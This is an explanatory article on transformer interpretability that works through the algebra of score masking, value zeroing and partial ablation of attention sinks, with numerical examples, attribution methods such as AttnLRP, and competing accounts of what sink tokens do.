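# Separating the joint effects of components in transformer ablation studies

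## What an attended token does, and what deleting it removes

An ablation study removes one part of a neural network and measures how the network's behaviour changes, to learn which parts a given ability depends on. The results are hard to interpret in transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, because many of their parts have two effects and removing a part ends both. The simplest case is a single token that other tokens attend to. That token takes up part of a fixed total of attention, and it also contributes a vector to the model's output. If the model gets worse without the token, either effect could be the reason.

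A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments in a language model and small image patches in a vision model. It first turns each token into a vector, then alternates two kinds of layers. Attention layers carry information between token positions, while MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks) transform the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms of a residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every attention head and MLP adds its output. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, so a layer can erase earlier information only by adding its negative.

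This additive structure makes ablation attractive because a researcher can remove one component's term from the sum and run the rest of the model. Inside an attention head, however, the terms depend on one another.

### One attention head, step by step

Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. We consider one head that is about to update the vector of one token, at position i.

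1. The head multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_i$ by a learned matrix, which gives the query $q_i$. A second matrix gives a key $k_j$ for every token j to which token i may attend. In a language model these are token i itself and the tokens before it. In a vision transformer they are all the tokens.
2. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of the two vectors. This number is the score of token j. For vectors of a given length, it is highest when query and key point in the same direction.
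3. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.
4. A third matrix gives a value $v_j$ for every token. The head multiplies each value by the weight of its token and adds up the products.
5. A fourth matrix, the output projection, maps this sum back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it to $x_i$.

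In the notation of Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, the head's result for token i, before the output projection, is

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i^\top k_l/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1.$$

The weight $A_{ij}$, also called attention mass, is the share of query i's attention that goes to key j. The attention pattern is the full table of these weights for one head on one input.

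Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while values and the output projection determine what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues treat these as separable operations, and much later work relies on that separation. They qualify it by noting that each weight depends on all the tokens the query could attend to, because the softmax divides by a total over all of them. A token's effect on the output is therefore independent of the other tokens only when the weights are fixed.

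In the attention formula, token j's value appears once, while its key appears in the numerator of its own weight and in the denominator of every other token's weight.

### Why one weight cannot change alone

Suppose a query gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to tokens A, B and C, and a researcher removes A from the softmax. The scores of B and C don't change, and their weights keep the same 3:1 ratio, but the weights must still sum to one, so they rise to 0.75 and 0.25. This rescaling is called renormalisation, and it makes the values of B and C enter the output 2.5 times as strongly as before.

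Because attention weights sum to 1, any edit that lowers A's weight must raise the other tokens' weights by the same total. A researcher who wants to keep B at 0.3 and C at 0.1 therefore has to leave A's weight at 0.6 and change the value vector it multiplies.

### What researchers remove, and what they put in its place

Ablation means replacing a component's activation (the number or vector it produces on a given input) with zero, an average or another stand-in, to see what depends on it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the ablation of attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little to performance. Researchers have since applied the method to single neurons, attention weights and the connections between components. Four targets matter most for this subject.

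| Target | The edit | Attention weights | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head's output | Replaces the head's whole result vector | Stay as they are in that head, but no longer affect the output | All drop out of that head's contribution |
| A key | Sets the token's score to minus infinity (score masking) | The token's weight becomes zero and the others grow | The token's value drops out, since its weight is zero |
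| A value | Sets the token's value vector to zero (value zeroing) | Stay as they are | The token's value drops out |
| A whole token | Deletes the token from the input, or its keys and values from memory | Change as under score masking, in every head and layer | The token's values drop out everywhere |

In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) use score masking and value zeroing side by side to distinguish changes in how attention is allocated from changes in the attended values. They add a third edit, value replacement, which replaces a position's value vector with the one from the same position on another input and leaves the attention weights unchanged.

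As the table shows, score masking removes a token's value as well as its key for the query in question. The masked token's value is multiplied by a weight of zero, and the other tokens divide up its share of the attention. Value zeroing removes only the token's value in that head.

The stand-in is a separate choice. Three are common:

- Zero. The edit sets the activation to zeros. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) sets out for attention heads, this removes both the head's average output and its variation from input to input.
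- The mean. The edit inserts the component's average over a reference set of inputs, which keeps the average and removes only the variation.
- Another input's activation. The edit inserts what the component produced on a contrasting input, a method that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists as resample ablation.

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but there is no special reason to consider it neutral, since a model may never produce it in normal operation. The location of the edit also matters, and Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, points out that researchers must zero a head before the output projection. The projection combines all the heads of a layer, so no slice of the layer's final output belongs to a single head.

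According to *Thinking Sparks!*, a large fall in performance after a component is completely removed shows only that the model needs that component. Researchers often treat such a fall as proof that the component is responsible for the ability being tested. The narrower reading is safer, and it leaves open how the component contributed.

### The attention sink

The question of the route matters most for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention from many queries, whatever the reason. In most language models, the first token of the text receives a large part of the attention of nearly all later tokens, regardless of which word it is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term.

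Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common the pattern is by counting the heads in which the first token receives, on average, more than 0.3 of the attention. These made up 77.00% of heads in GPT2-XL, 97.49% in Mistral-7B and 99.02% in LLaMA3-8B. When they fed LLaMA3-8B random tokens instead of natural text, the figure was still 91.23%, so the sink can hardly depend on what the text says.

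Xiao and colleagues trace the pattern to the requirement that a query's attention weights add up to one, even when the query matches none of the available keys well. The surplus weight has to go to some token, and the first token is convenient because almost every later token can attend to it.

Definitions of an attention sink differ on whether it must carry little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, requires a sink to carry little information as well as attract much attention. Fesser and colleagues define it by attention alone, because the same attention pattern can accompany a value close to zero or a value that gives many tokens a substantial shared update. The definition by attention alone is more useful for ablation studies because it leaves open how much information the sink carries, which the experiment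 is supposed to determine.

Ablating a sink is especially ambiguous because the sink takes so much of the attention that deleting it greatly increases the weights of the other tokens. Its value is often small, as Gu and colleagues observed for the first token in LLaMA3-8B, so losing that value, though more visible, may matter less than the change in the other tokens' weights.

If token A in the earlier example has a weight of 0.6 and a value of zero, it adds nothing to the head's output, but deleting it multiplies that output by 2.5. Large gaps between attention and contribution also occur in trained models that process images and text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, in the models with sinks that it examines, the sinks among the image tokens hold 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where they are most prominent, but supply 3% to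 16% of the size of the attention output.

### The problem, and a case of wrong attribution

When a researcher deletes a token, the model loses the token's value, which some later computation may have needed. The other tokens also receive extra weight, which may push the head's output outside the range that later layers can use. If performance falls, either change or both may be responsible, and the size of the fall does not show which. The two changes can also partly cancel, so a token may have been doing something even if deleting it does little harm.

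The experiment with which Xiao and colleagues introduced attention sinks is easy to misinterpret. They wanted language models to process very long texts with limited memory. A language model stores the keys and values of the tokens it has already processed, and one way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. They ran Llama-2-13B this way on a 65,000-token book, storing keys and values for at most 1,024 tokens, and measured its perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

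| Tokens in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 1,024 most recent | 5158.07 |
| The first 4 and the 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

In the third row, four line breaks repair nearly all of the damage, although they have none of the meaning of the book's opening words. This rules out lost content as the cause of the collapse. The first two rows alone would have suggested that the opening words contain something the model needs tens of thousands of tokens later.

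The severity of the collapse also differs widely between models. On a longer sample of text, dropping the first four tokens raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 9.59 to 3359.95, but that of Falcon-7B only from 12.12 to 17.90. A researcher who tested only Falcon might have mistaken the effect for an ordinary loss of context.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax denominator, the sum that normalizes every attention weight. The first tokens contribute a large part of this sum, so removing them from memory shifts the remaining weights far from their normal distribution. If the first tokens held nine tenths of a query's attention, removing them would multiply every other weight by ten. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the line-break result.

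Swapping the first four tokens for line breaks rules out the meaning of the words as the cause, but it does not separate the effect of the lost value from that of the renormalisation. The line breaks have their own keys and values, so they restore the sink's share of the attention and also give later tokens a value vector from those positions. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs an edit that changes one and holds the other fixed. Value zeroing comes closest, since it removes only the value vector and leaves the sink's share of the attention unchanged.

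## What masking and value zeroing each subtract, in algebra

The attention formula gives the exact size of the change that value zeroing and score masking each make to a head's output. Take one query in one head, and call the token to be removed s, its attention weight $a$ and its value $v_s$. The other tokens share the remaining weight, $1-a$. Let $m$ be the average of their values, in which each value counts in proportion to its token's weight:

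$$m = \frac{1}{1-a}\sum_{j \neq s} A_j v_j, \qquad o = a\,v_s + (1-a)\,m.$$

The head's output $o$ is therefore a mix of $v_s$ and $m$. Value zeroing deletes $a v_s$ and leaves $(1-a)m$. Score masking sets $a$ to zero, which leaves $m$ at full strength. Subtracting the original output from each result gives the two changes:

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = -a\,v_s, \qquad \Delta_{\text{mask}} = a\,(m - v_s).$$

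Let $B = a v_s$ be the value contribution, which token $s$ adds to the output. Let $C = a m$ be the renormalisation term, which the other tokens add when they receive the share $a$. Value zeroing changes the output by $-B$, and masking changes it by $C - B$.

Zheng and colleagues also use $B$ and $C$, but for a whole attention layer in a model that controls robots. Their $B$ and $C$ combine all the layer's heads, then pass through the output projection and a gate, which scales the layer's result by a set of factors before the model adds it to the residual stream. Both steps are linear when the gate's factors are held fixed, so the changes are still $-B$ and $C-B$. But the condition for masking to do nothing is looser, because $B$ only has to equal $C$ after the heads are combined, projected and gated. This can happen even if $v_s$ differs from $m$ in every head.

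These formulas hold the queries, keys and values fixed, so they describe the immediate effect in the edited layer. If a researcher edits every layer, the later layers receive different inputs and have a different $a$, $v_s$ and $m$. The average $m$ is also numerically unstable when $a$ is close to one, because its formula divides by $1-a$. Zheng and colleagues found that $C-B$ was on average 1.9 times as large as $B$ for the first token in the input, but to avoid this instability they excluded queries that put more than 0.9999 of their attention on that token in any head. This kept 97.2% of the queries overall but only about half in the layer where the token received the most attention, so the average poorly represents the case where attention to the token is strongest.

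### A worked example

Suppose a query can attend to three tokens, s, t and u. Raising e to the power of their scores gives 16, 3 and 1, which sum to 20.

| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | ln 16 ≈ 2.77 | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) |
| t | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.15 | (2, 0) |
| u | 0 | 0.05 | (0, 4) |

The head's output is 0.80 × (0.1, 0) + 0.15 × (2, 0) + 0.05 × (0, 4) = (0.38, 0.20). Zeroing the value of s removes $B$ = (0.08, 0) and leaves (0.30, 0.20). Masking s raises the weights of t and u to 0.75 and 0.25, so the output becomes $m$ = (1.5, 1.0). The renormalisation term $C$ is 0.80 × (1.5, 1.0) = (1.2, 0.8).

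Zeroing shifts the output by about a fifth of its original length, while masking shifts it by more than three times that length. The head therefore appears to depend on token s under masking but hardly at all under zeroing.

Now give s the value (1.5, 1.0), which equals $m$, and leave the scores as they are.

| | $v_s$ = (0.1, 0) | $v_s$ = (1.5, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Original output | (0.38, 0.20) | (1.5, 1.0) |
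| After value zeroing | (0.30, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.20) |
| After score masking | (1.5, 1.0) | (1.5, 1.0) |

The results are now reversed, with masking changing nothing and zeroing removing four fifths of the output. Token s holds 0.80 of the attention in both columns, but a researcher who used only one of the methods would call it vital in one column and useless in the other. A researcher who used only the other method would reach the opposite conclusion in each column.

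Zeroing measures how far $v_s$ is from the zero vector, while masking measures how far it is from $m$, the attention-weighted average of the other values. For a single query, masking $s$ has exactly the same effect as keeping all the weights and replacing $v_s$ with $m$. But $m$ depends on the query, so no single replacement vector reproduces masking for every query.

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) uses a similar-looking edit in an image generator. Among other changes, it replaces a sink's value with the mean of the other values. In the example, the plain mean of the values of t and u is (1, 2), and inserting it gives an output of (1.1, 1.8). Masking gives (1.5, 1.0) because it weights t three times as heavily as u.

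Masking and zeroing also produce outputs that point in the same direction, because the masked output is always the zeroed output divided by $1-a$. Here, that makes the masked output five times as long. The difference in length matters to later layers because the model adds the head's output to a residual stream that holds many other contributions, and the longer vector shifts the sum much further.

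### Zeroing a key, and masking in part

Researchers can also set the key vector of s to zero, which differs from both masking and value zeroing. The dot product of any query with a zero vector is 0, so the score of s becomes 0, whereas masking sets it to minus infinity. Because e^0 = 1, the three exponentials become 1, 3 and 1, and the weights become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The output is (1.22, 0.80). Token s loses most of its weight but still has as much as u.

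The effect of zeroing a token's key depends on the token's original attention score. Token u already has a score of 0, so zeroing its key changes nothing, whereas masking it would remove its whole contribution. If a token's score is negative, zeroing its key makes the query attend to it more. Zeroing keys to remove tokens will therefore remove some only in part and strengthen others.

Partial masking gives direct control over the dose. Wu and Summa add $\log \eta$ to a token's score, where $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. This multiplies the token's exponential by $\eta$, and the softmax then renormalises:

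$$a' = \frac{\eta a}{1 - a + \eta a}, \qquad \Delta = (a - a')(m - v_s).$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ changes nothing, and setting $\eta = 0$ is full masking, which Wu and Summa approximate by subtracting 10,000 from the score. Applying their series of doses to token s gives the following.

| $\eta$ | Weight of s | Head output | Share of the full masking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | (0.38, 0.20) | 0% |
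| 0.5 | 0.67 | (0.57, 0.33) | 17% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | (0.80, 0.50) | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | (1.10, 0.71) | 64% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | (1.45, 0.96) | 95% |
| 0 | 0 | (1.50, 1.00) | 100% |

When a token starts with a large share of the attention, its weight falls proportionally much less than $\eta$. An $\eta$ of 0.5 only lowers a weight of 0.80 to 0.67. When the share is small, the weight falls almost in proportion to $\eta$. In Stable Diffusion 3, the image generator that Wu and Summa mainly study, the most attended key receives about 9.5% of the attention on average in the layer where attention is most concentrated. An $\eta$ of 0.5 would lower such a share to about 5%. The same series of doses therefore tests very different ranges of attention in different models. If a sink still holds half the attention at $\eta = 0.25$, a flat response down to that dose would mean little.

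Key zeroing fits the same formula, with $\eta = e^{-\text{old score}}$. For s, $\eta$ is 1/16, which again gives a weight of 0.2.

Partial ablation is simpler on the value side. Zheng and colleagues multiply a value by $\lambda$ while keeping the key and the weights fixed, which changes the output by $-(1-\lambda)B$. Halving the value removes exactly half of $B$, however large the token's share is.

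### A two-by-two design

A researcher can separate the two effects of masking, the released share and the lost value, by varying them independently, which requires four conditions.

| | Value of s written | Value of s not written |
|---|---|---|
| Attention share kept | Original run: $o$ = (0.38, 0.20) | Value zeroing: $o - B$ = (0.30, 0.20) |
| Attention share released | Masking, with $a v_s$ added back: $o + C$ = (1.58, 1.00) | Score masking: $o - B + C$ = (1.50, 1.00) |

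To create the condition at the lower left, the researcher masks s, lets the softmax renormalise, and then manually adds the stored vector $a v_s$ from the original run to the head's output. This condition is derived from the formulas above, not taken from the literature. Zheng and colleagues ran the other three, and Wu and Summa varied scores and values in separate series.

Masking already removes the value from the output, so using masking plus zeroing as the fourth condition has the same effect as masking alone. The joint edit changes the output by $C-B$, while the separate edits add up to $C-2B$. Comparing the two would show an interaction of size $B$ that comes only from counting the lost value twice.

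In the design with the value added back, the effects add with no interaction at the head's output. Releasing the share adds $C$ = (1.2, 0.8) whether or not the head writes the value, and dropping the value subtracts $B$ = (0.08, 0) whether or not the share is released.

An interaction can arise only downstream, where the model processes the head's output nonlinearly. Suppose an MLP neuron takes the first coordinate of that output as input and outputs only the amount above 1.5. It produces 0 in the original run, 0 after zeroing and 0 after masking, but 0.08 when the researcher masks s and adds its value back. The value of s affects this neuron only once the other tokens have taken over its share of attention, which the three standard conditions would not reveal.

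Without the fourth condition, a researcher can still compare masking with zeroing. Both leave out the value of s, so any difference in the model's behaviour comes from $C$. This difference is the effect of releasing the share when the value is absent. The researcher still doesn't know whether the effect is the same when the value is present.

The fourth condition also has a weakness, because its weights (0.80, 0.75 and 0.25) sum to 1.8, which no set of scores can produce. Such weights never occurred in training, so if the model's behaviour changes sharply, the unusual size of the output could be the cause. The risk grows with $a$ and is greatest for strong sinks.

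### Masking several keys at once

Studies of attention sinks often remove more than one token, as Xiao and colleagues did with the first four tokens of a book. The algebra for a set of tokens comes from work on prefix tuning, a way of adapting a language model without changing its weights. Prefix tuning adds a few trained keys and values, called a prefix, to every attention layer. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, show that the head's output is then a mix of two separate attention results:

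$$o = (1-\lambda)\,\text{Attn}(\text{rest}) + \lambda\,\text{Attn}(\text{prefix}).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the sum of the attention weights on the prefix, and is unrelated to the factor $\lambda$ for scaling a value. Each $\text{Attn}$ is the head's output when it attends only to that group. The derivation doesn't require the prefix to be trained or to come first, so the identity holds for any set $S$ of tokens. If $m_S$ is the attention output over $S$ and $m$ is the output over all other tokens, then zeroing every value in $S$ changes the head's output by $-\lambda m_S$, and masking $S$ changes it by $\lambda(m - m_S)$. These are the single-token formulas with the set's total weight $\lambda$ in place of $a$.

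The identity also shows that adding tokens is the reverse of masking. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) writes the output with a single denominator shared by the prefix and the ordinary input. Adding the prefix therefore multiplies the contribution of every other token by $1-\lambda$, whatever the prefix itself contributes.

The effects of zeroing the values of individual tokens add up to the effect of zeroing them together, but the effects of masking individual tokens do not. The example shows this for tokens s and t by giving the change in the output for each edit.

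| Edit | s alone | t alone | Sum of the two | s and t together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | (−0.08, 0) | (−0.30, 0) | (−0.38, 0) | (−0.38, 0) |
| Score masking | (1.12, 0.80) | (−0.29, 0.04) | (0.83, 0.84) | (−0.38, 3.80) |

Masking both s and t moves all the attention to u, which has value (0, 4) and had a weight of only 0.05 before. Masking either one alone has a very different result, because the other is already heavily attended and absorbs most of the freed attention. So masked keys interact inside the head, even though $B$ and $C$ add exactly for any one key or any one set of keys. A researcher who masks sinks one by one and finds little effect cannot conclude that masking them together would also have little effect.

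The same algebra applies wherever a softmax mixes vectors. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studies an architecture in which each layer receives a softmax-weighted average of earlier layers' outputs instead of their sum, as in an ordinary transformer. His ablation sets the weights of a chosen group of sources to zero and divides the remaining weights by their sum. He applied it to two 0.6-billion-parameter models on 200 artificial retrieval questions with four possible answers each.

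One of these was an ordinary model that Javadov loaded into the new architecture with fixed weights, which gave the current state of the computation an average weight of 0.84. Removing that source lowered accuracy from 0.560 to 0.305, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. It also made the remaining sources enter about six times as strongly as before. The loss of the current state seems the more likely cause of the drop in accuracy, but the drop alone doesn't establish that.

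The other model learned its weights in training. Its summary of the most recently completed group of layers held 8.5% to 9.9% of the weight, and removing that summary had no detectable effect. Given the formula $\lambda(m - m_S)$, this could mean that the weight was too small to matter or that the other sources together supplied a similar vector. Javadov similarly notes that such ablations test whether a model relies on a pathway, and that a pathway may still carry information that other pathways can replace.

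### What changes between two inputs

So far the input has stayed the same while a researcher edited the head. When two inputs differ, the weights and the values usually both change. Let $A$ be the attention pattern and $V$ the values on one input, and let $\Delta A$ and $\Delta V$ be the differences on the other. Multiplying out $(A+\Delta A)(V+\Delta V)$ and subtracting $AV$ gives three terms:

$$\Delta(AV) = (\Delta A)\,V + A\,(\Delta V) + (\Delta A)(\Delta V).$$

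The three terms are the effect of changing the weights while keeping the old values, the effect of changing the values while keeping the old weights, and the product of the two changes, which is nonzero only if both change.

To see how large the product can be in the example, suppose that on a second input the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the value of s is (1.5, 1.0). The output moves from (0.38, 0.20) to (1.5, 1.0), a change of (1.12, 0.80).

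| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| New weights, old values | (0.84, 0.60) |
| Old weights, new values | (1.12, 0.80) |
| Product of both changes | (−0.84, −0.60) |

The product cancels the effect of the new weights completely, because once the value of s equals the average of the other values, how much attention s receives makes no difference. The weights account for three quarters of the total change if a researcher changes them first, but none of it if the values change first. The algebra gives no reason to prefer either order.

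Masking and zeroing are special cases of this expansion. Zeroing changes only $V$, and masking changes only $A$, since the value vector of s still exists but has no weight. The value contribution $B$ lost in masking is therefore attributed to attention in this expansion, but to the value in the two-by-two design. The claim that an effect "comes from attention" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies which account applies.

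### How attribution methods divide the product

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a model's result without removing the parts one at a time. They face the same problem, because they must credit each product $A_j v_j$ to the weight, the value or both. One family, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each step.

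*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of LRP for transformers that credits both the attention weights and the values. An earlier version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and credits only the values. AttnLRP gives exactly half of the credit for each product to the weight and half to the value, according to the rules set out in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

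An equal split follows if the baseline is a head whose weights and values are all zero. Both $\Delta A V$ and $A \Delta V$ are then zero, the whole output is the product term, and averaging over the two possible orders gives each factor half. CP-LRP corresponds to value zeroing, where the baseline keeps the weights and sets only the values to zero. The all-zero baseline is harder to interpret because no softmax can produce weights that are all zero.

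AttnLRP then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the scores. In *AttnLRP*, the relevance of a score $z_s$ is

$$R(z_s) = z_s\Big(R(A_s) - A_s \sum_j R(A_j)\Big).$$

The subtracted sum accounts for the competition between tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that this rule is equivalent to multiplying each score by its gradient, the rate at which the result changes with the score.

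In the worked example, the result to be explained is the sum of the two output coordinates, 0.58. CP-LRP assigns token s a contribution of 0.08, the same amount that zeroing its value would remove. AttnLRP assigns 0.04 to the token's value and −0.53 to its score, and half of the score's amount goes to the query. The two methods therefore give the token's contribution opposite signs. Masking s agrees in sign with AttnLRP, since it raises the result from 0.58 to 2.50 by removing the token's large share of the attention, which was lowering the output.

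AttnLRP still falls well short of the full masking effect, partly because it uses the gradient. The output changes with the score of s at the rate $a(1-a)(v_s - m)$. As $a$ approaches one, this rate falls to zero, while the effect of masking, $a(m - v_s)$, keeps growing. A method that depends on small changes in the score is therefore least reliable for the strongest sinks.

The comparison came out the other way in a trained model. You et al. fine-tuned BERT to judge the sentiment of film reviews and compared each method's credits with the result of masking one token at a time. On the short review sentences in SST, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer reviews in IMDB, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. You et al. attribute much of the gap on SST to errors in passing relevance through the softmax, and most of the improvement came from bypassing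 that step in the middle and later layers.

This doesn't show that renormalisation hardly matters in BERT. Their reference measurement masks tokens, so it contains both $B$ and $C$, and a correlation of 0.52 leaves nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained. The ranking also depends on the test. When they removed tokens in order of importance and tracked BERT's predictions, AttnLRP separated relevant from irrelevant tokens slightly better on SST (0.83 against 0.79), and CP-LRP did so on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36).

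The equal split also has the problem that credit depends on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues show with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, halving the credit at each step gives 2, 3 and 4 credits of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the credits are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the three numbers to zero removes the full 24 in both cases.

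You et al. found the same dependence in two small image classifiers that used attention without a softmax. The classifiers had identical weights and computed the same function, but multiplied queries, keys and values in a different order. AttnLRP's credits for the two correlated at only 0.79, and neither set correlated above 0.08 with the effect of removing single pixels. The softmax in ordinary attention prevents this reordering, so the experiment does not measure the size of the error in a standard transformer.

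## What attention weights and value norms can show

A researcher can learn a good deal about a head before editing anything by running the model on ordinary input and recording the attention weights and value vectors. Most attention plots show only the weights and omit the value vectors they multiply.

Kobayashi and colleagues made this point in 2020, in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*. They proposed measuring norm-weighted attention, the length of the weighted value, $\|A_{ij}v_j\|$. According to Fesser and colleagues, this measure showed that heads attending heavily to special tokens often transmit almost nothing. Clark and colleagues had suspected this in 2019, when they saw many BERT heads attend almost exclusively to the token that separates two sentences. They suggested that a head does this when its operation doesn't apply to the current token.

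### How the size of the value changes the ranking

The example from the previous section shows how far the two rankings can differ. The last column gives a newer measure, the contribution weight.

| Token | Attention weight | Norm of the value | Norm-weighted attention | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| t | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| u | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

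Token s has the most attention but the smallest norm-weighted attention. Norm-weighted attention, $\|A_{is}v_s\|$, is the length of the value contribution $B$. It therefore equals the size of the immediate change that value zeroing would make, and a researcher can calculate it from one run without zeroing anything.

Norm-weighted attention contains no information about the renormalisation term $C$. In the table, s has a norm-weighted attention of 0.08, but masking it changes the output by a vector of length 1.38. In the earlier variant where s has the value (1.5, 1.0), its norm-weighted attention is 1.44, by far the largest of the three, but masking it does not change the output. A researcher could calculate $C$ from the same recording, but studies that report only value norms leave it out.

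A norm also has no direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add it by measuring how much of each weighted value points the same way as the output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i, A_{ij}v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, v_j).$$

In this formula, each value has already passed through the output projection. The contribution weights sum to one across tokens, but an individual weight can be negative, which means that the token's contribution points partly in the opposite direction to the output. Suppose s has the value (−0.2, 0). Its norm-weighted attention is 0.16, still the smallest of the three, while its contribution weight is −0.38. The output has a length of 0.24, about a third less than the 0.36 it would have if the contribution from s were set to zero.

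To test the measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in four language models by several measures, set the values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded the change in perplexity on mathematical word problems and educational web pages. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best at every removal rate, and raw attention weights did worst. Multiplying the attention weights by the value norms gave results in between, so both the size and the direction of the values carried information.

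Two features of the test limit what it implies for sinks. It removes tokens by value zeroing, which favours any measure built from $B$ over raw attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also exempted sinks from removal in the main comparison, because deleting them distorts the scores of the attention-based measures. Their separate claim about sinks is that the first token's value points away from the other tokens' values and so suppresses their contribution. If this is right, a sink's value norm will understate its role.

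### The first token as a bias on the key side

Gu and colleagues examined the first token, the usual attention sink in language models, in LLaMA3-8B. From about the second layer on, the first token's residual stream has a much larger norm than the average for the other tokens. Its keys and values, however, have much smaller norms than those of the other tokens.

The combination is possible because the model rescales each residual-stream vector before it computes queries, keys and values. The first token's vector has a few very large coordinates. Rescaling keeps these dominant and shrinks the rest, which leaves a vector of ordinary size in an unusual direction. The learned matrices then turn this direction into a short key and a short value.

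A short key can still attract attention, because the score also depends on the angle between query and key. For a query of length 1, a key of length 2 with a cosine of 0.8 to the query scores 1.6, while a key of length 10 with a cosine of 0.05 scores only 0.5. Gu and colleagues found this pattern in LLaMA3-8B. For the first token, the product of the query and key lengths was comparatively small and the cosine was large, so the angle produces the attention sink.

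They conclude that the first token acts like a key bias, storing extra attention and contributing no value. If its value vector were exactly zero, the token would affect the output only through the softmax denominator, where a high score scales down the contributions of all other tokens by the same factor.

An experiment by Gu and colleagues fits this account. When they filled the input with copies of one random token, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell to 0.00% in Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. These models encode position only within the attention scores, so identical tokens have identical residual streams at every position. All the copies then have the enormous coordinates, none of their keys stands out, and the attention spreads over them. GPT2-XL, which adds a different vector at each position, still had a sink on the first token in 62.28% of heads.

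The first token also carries little information. It can attend only to itself, so its residual stream at every depth depends on that token alone. Its value could still be a useful constant, even with a small norm. Gu and colleagues later trained models in which a learned key with a value of zero took over the sink, which is stronger evidence than the norms.

They say there is no principled way to choose the threshold of 0.3, so their percentages are approximate. The count also tends to decrease as sequences get longer, and it decreases more with a stricter threshold.

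### A sink that tags other tokens

Some sinks appear later in the text, at positions that depend on the input. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) argues that the bias account explains these poorly, because a bias should not depend on the sequence. The idea that a sink switches a head off does not explain why some heads have several sinks, since one would be enough.

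Their alternative is a mechanism they call "catch, tag, and release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, and the head adds the sink's value to each of them as a common tag. The tokens then continue through the residual stream, where later layers can use the tag to tell the group apart from other tokens.

The evidence from a trained model is observational. In one layer 3 head of the language model Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found two sinks, each of which attracted different later tokens. When they reduced the head's outputs to their two or three main directions of variation, the tokens grouped by the sink they attended to. The inputs to the MLP in layer 17 grouped similarly.

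The grouping in layer 3 follows almost directly from the attention formula, because tokens that attend mainly to the same sink receive nearly the same vector. The similar grouping in layer 17 shows that the tag can persist for many layers, but not that any later computation uses it, since information stays in the residual stream unless a layer cancels it.

Zhang and colleagues also built a small model in which the tag is clearly useful. The input is a series of numbers with one separator, and the task is to average the numbers that come after it. Each token has two coordinates, one for the number and one for the tag. A number $x$ starts as $(x, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -g)$, where $g$ is large. With the input 3, 1, separator, 2, 6 and $g = 100$, the two layers work as follows.

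1. In the first layer, the numbers 2 and 6 each give the separator a score of 100 and no other token more than 37. Nearly all their attention therefore goes to the separator.
2. The separator's value is (0, 100). The head adds it to both numbers, which become (2, 99) and (6, 99).
3. The numbers 3 and 1 come before the separator and cannot attend to it. They end the first layer with a tag of 0, as does the separator itself.
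4. In the second layer, the last token's scores are proportional to the tags. It divides its attention equally between 2 and 6, reads their first coordinates and outputs 4.

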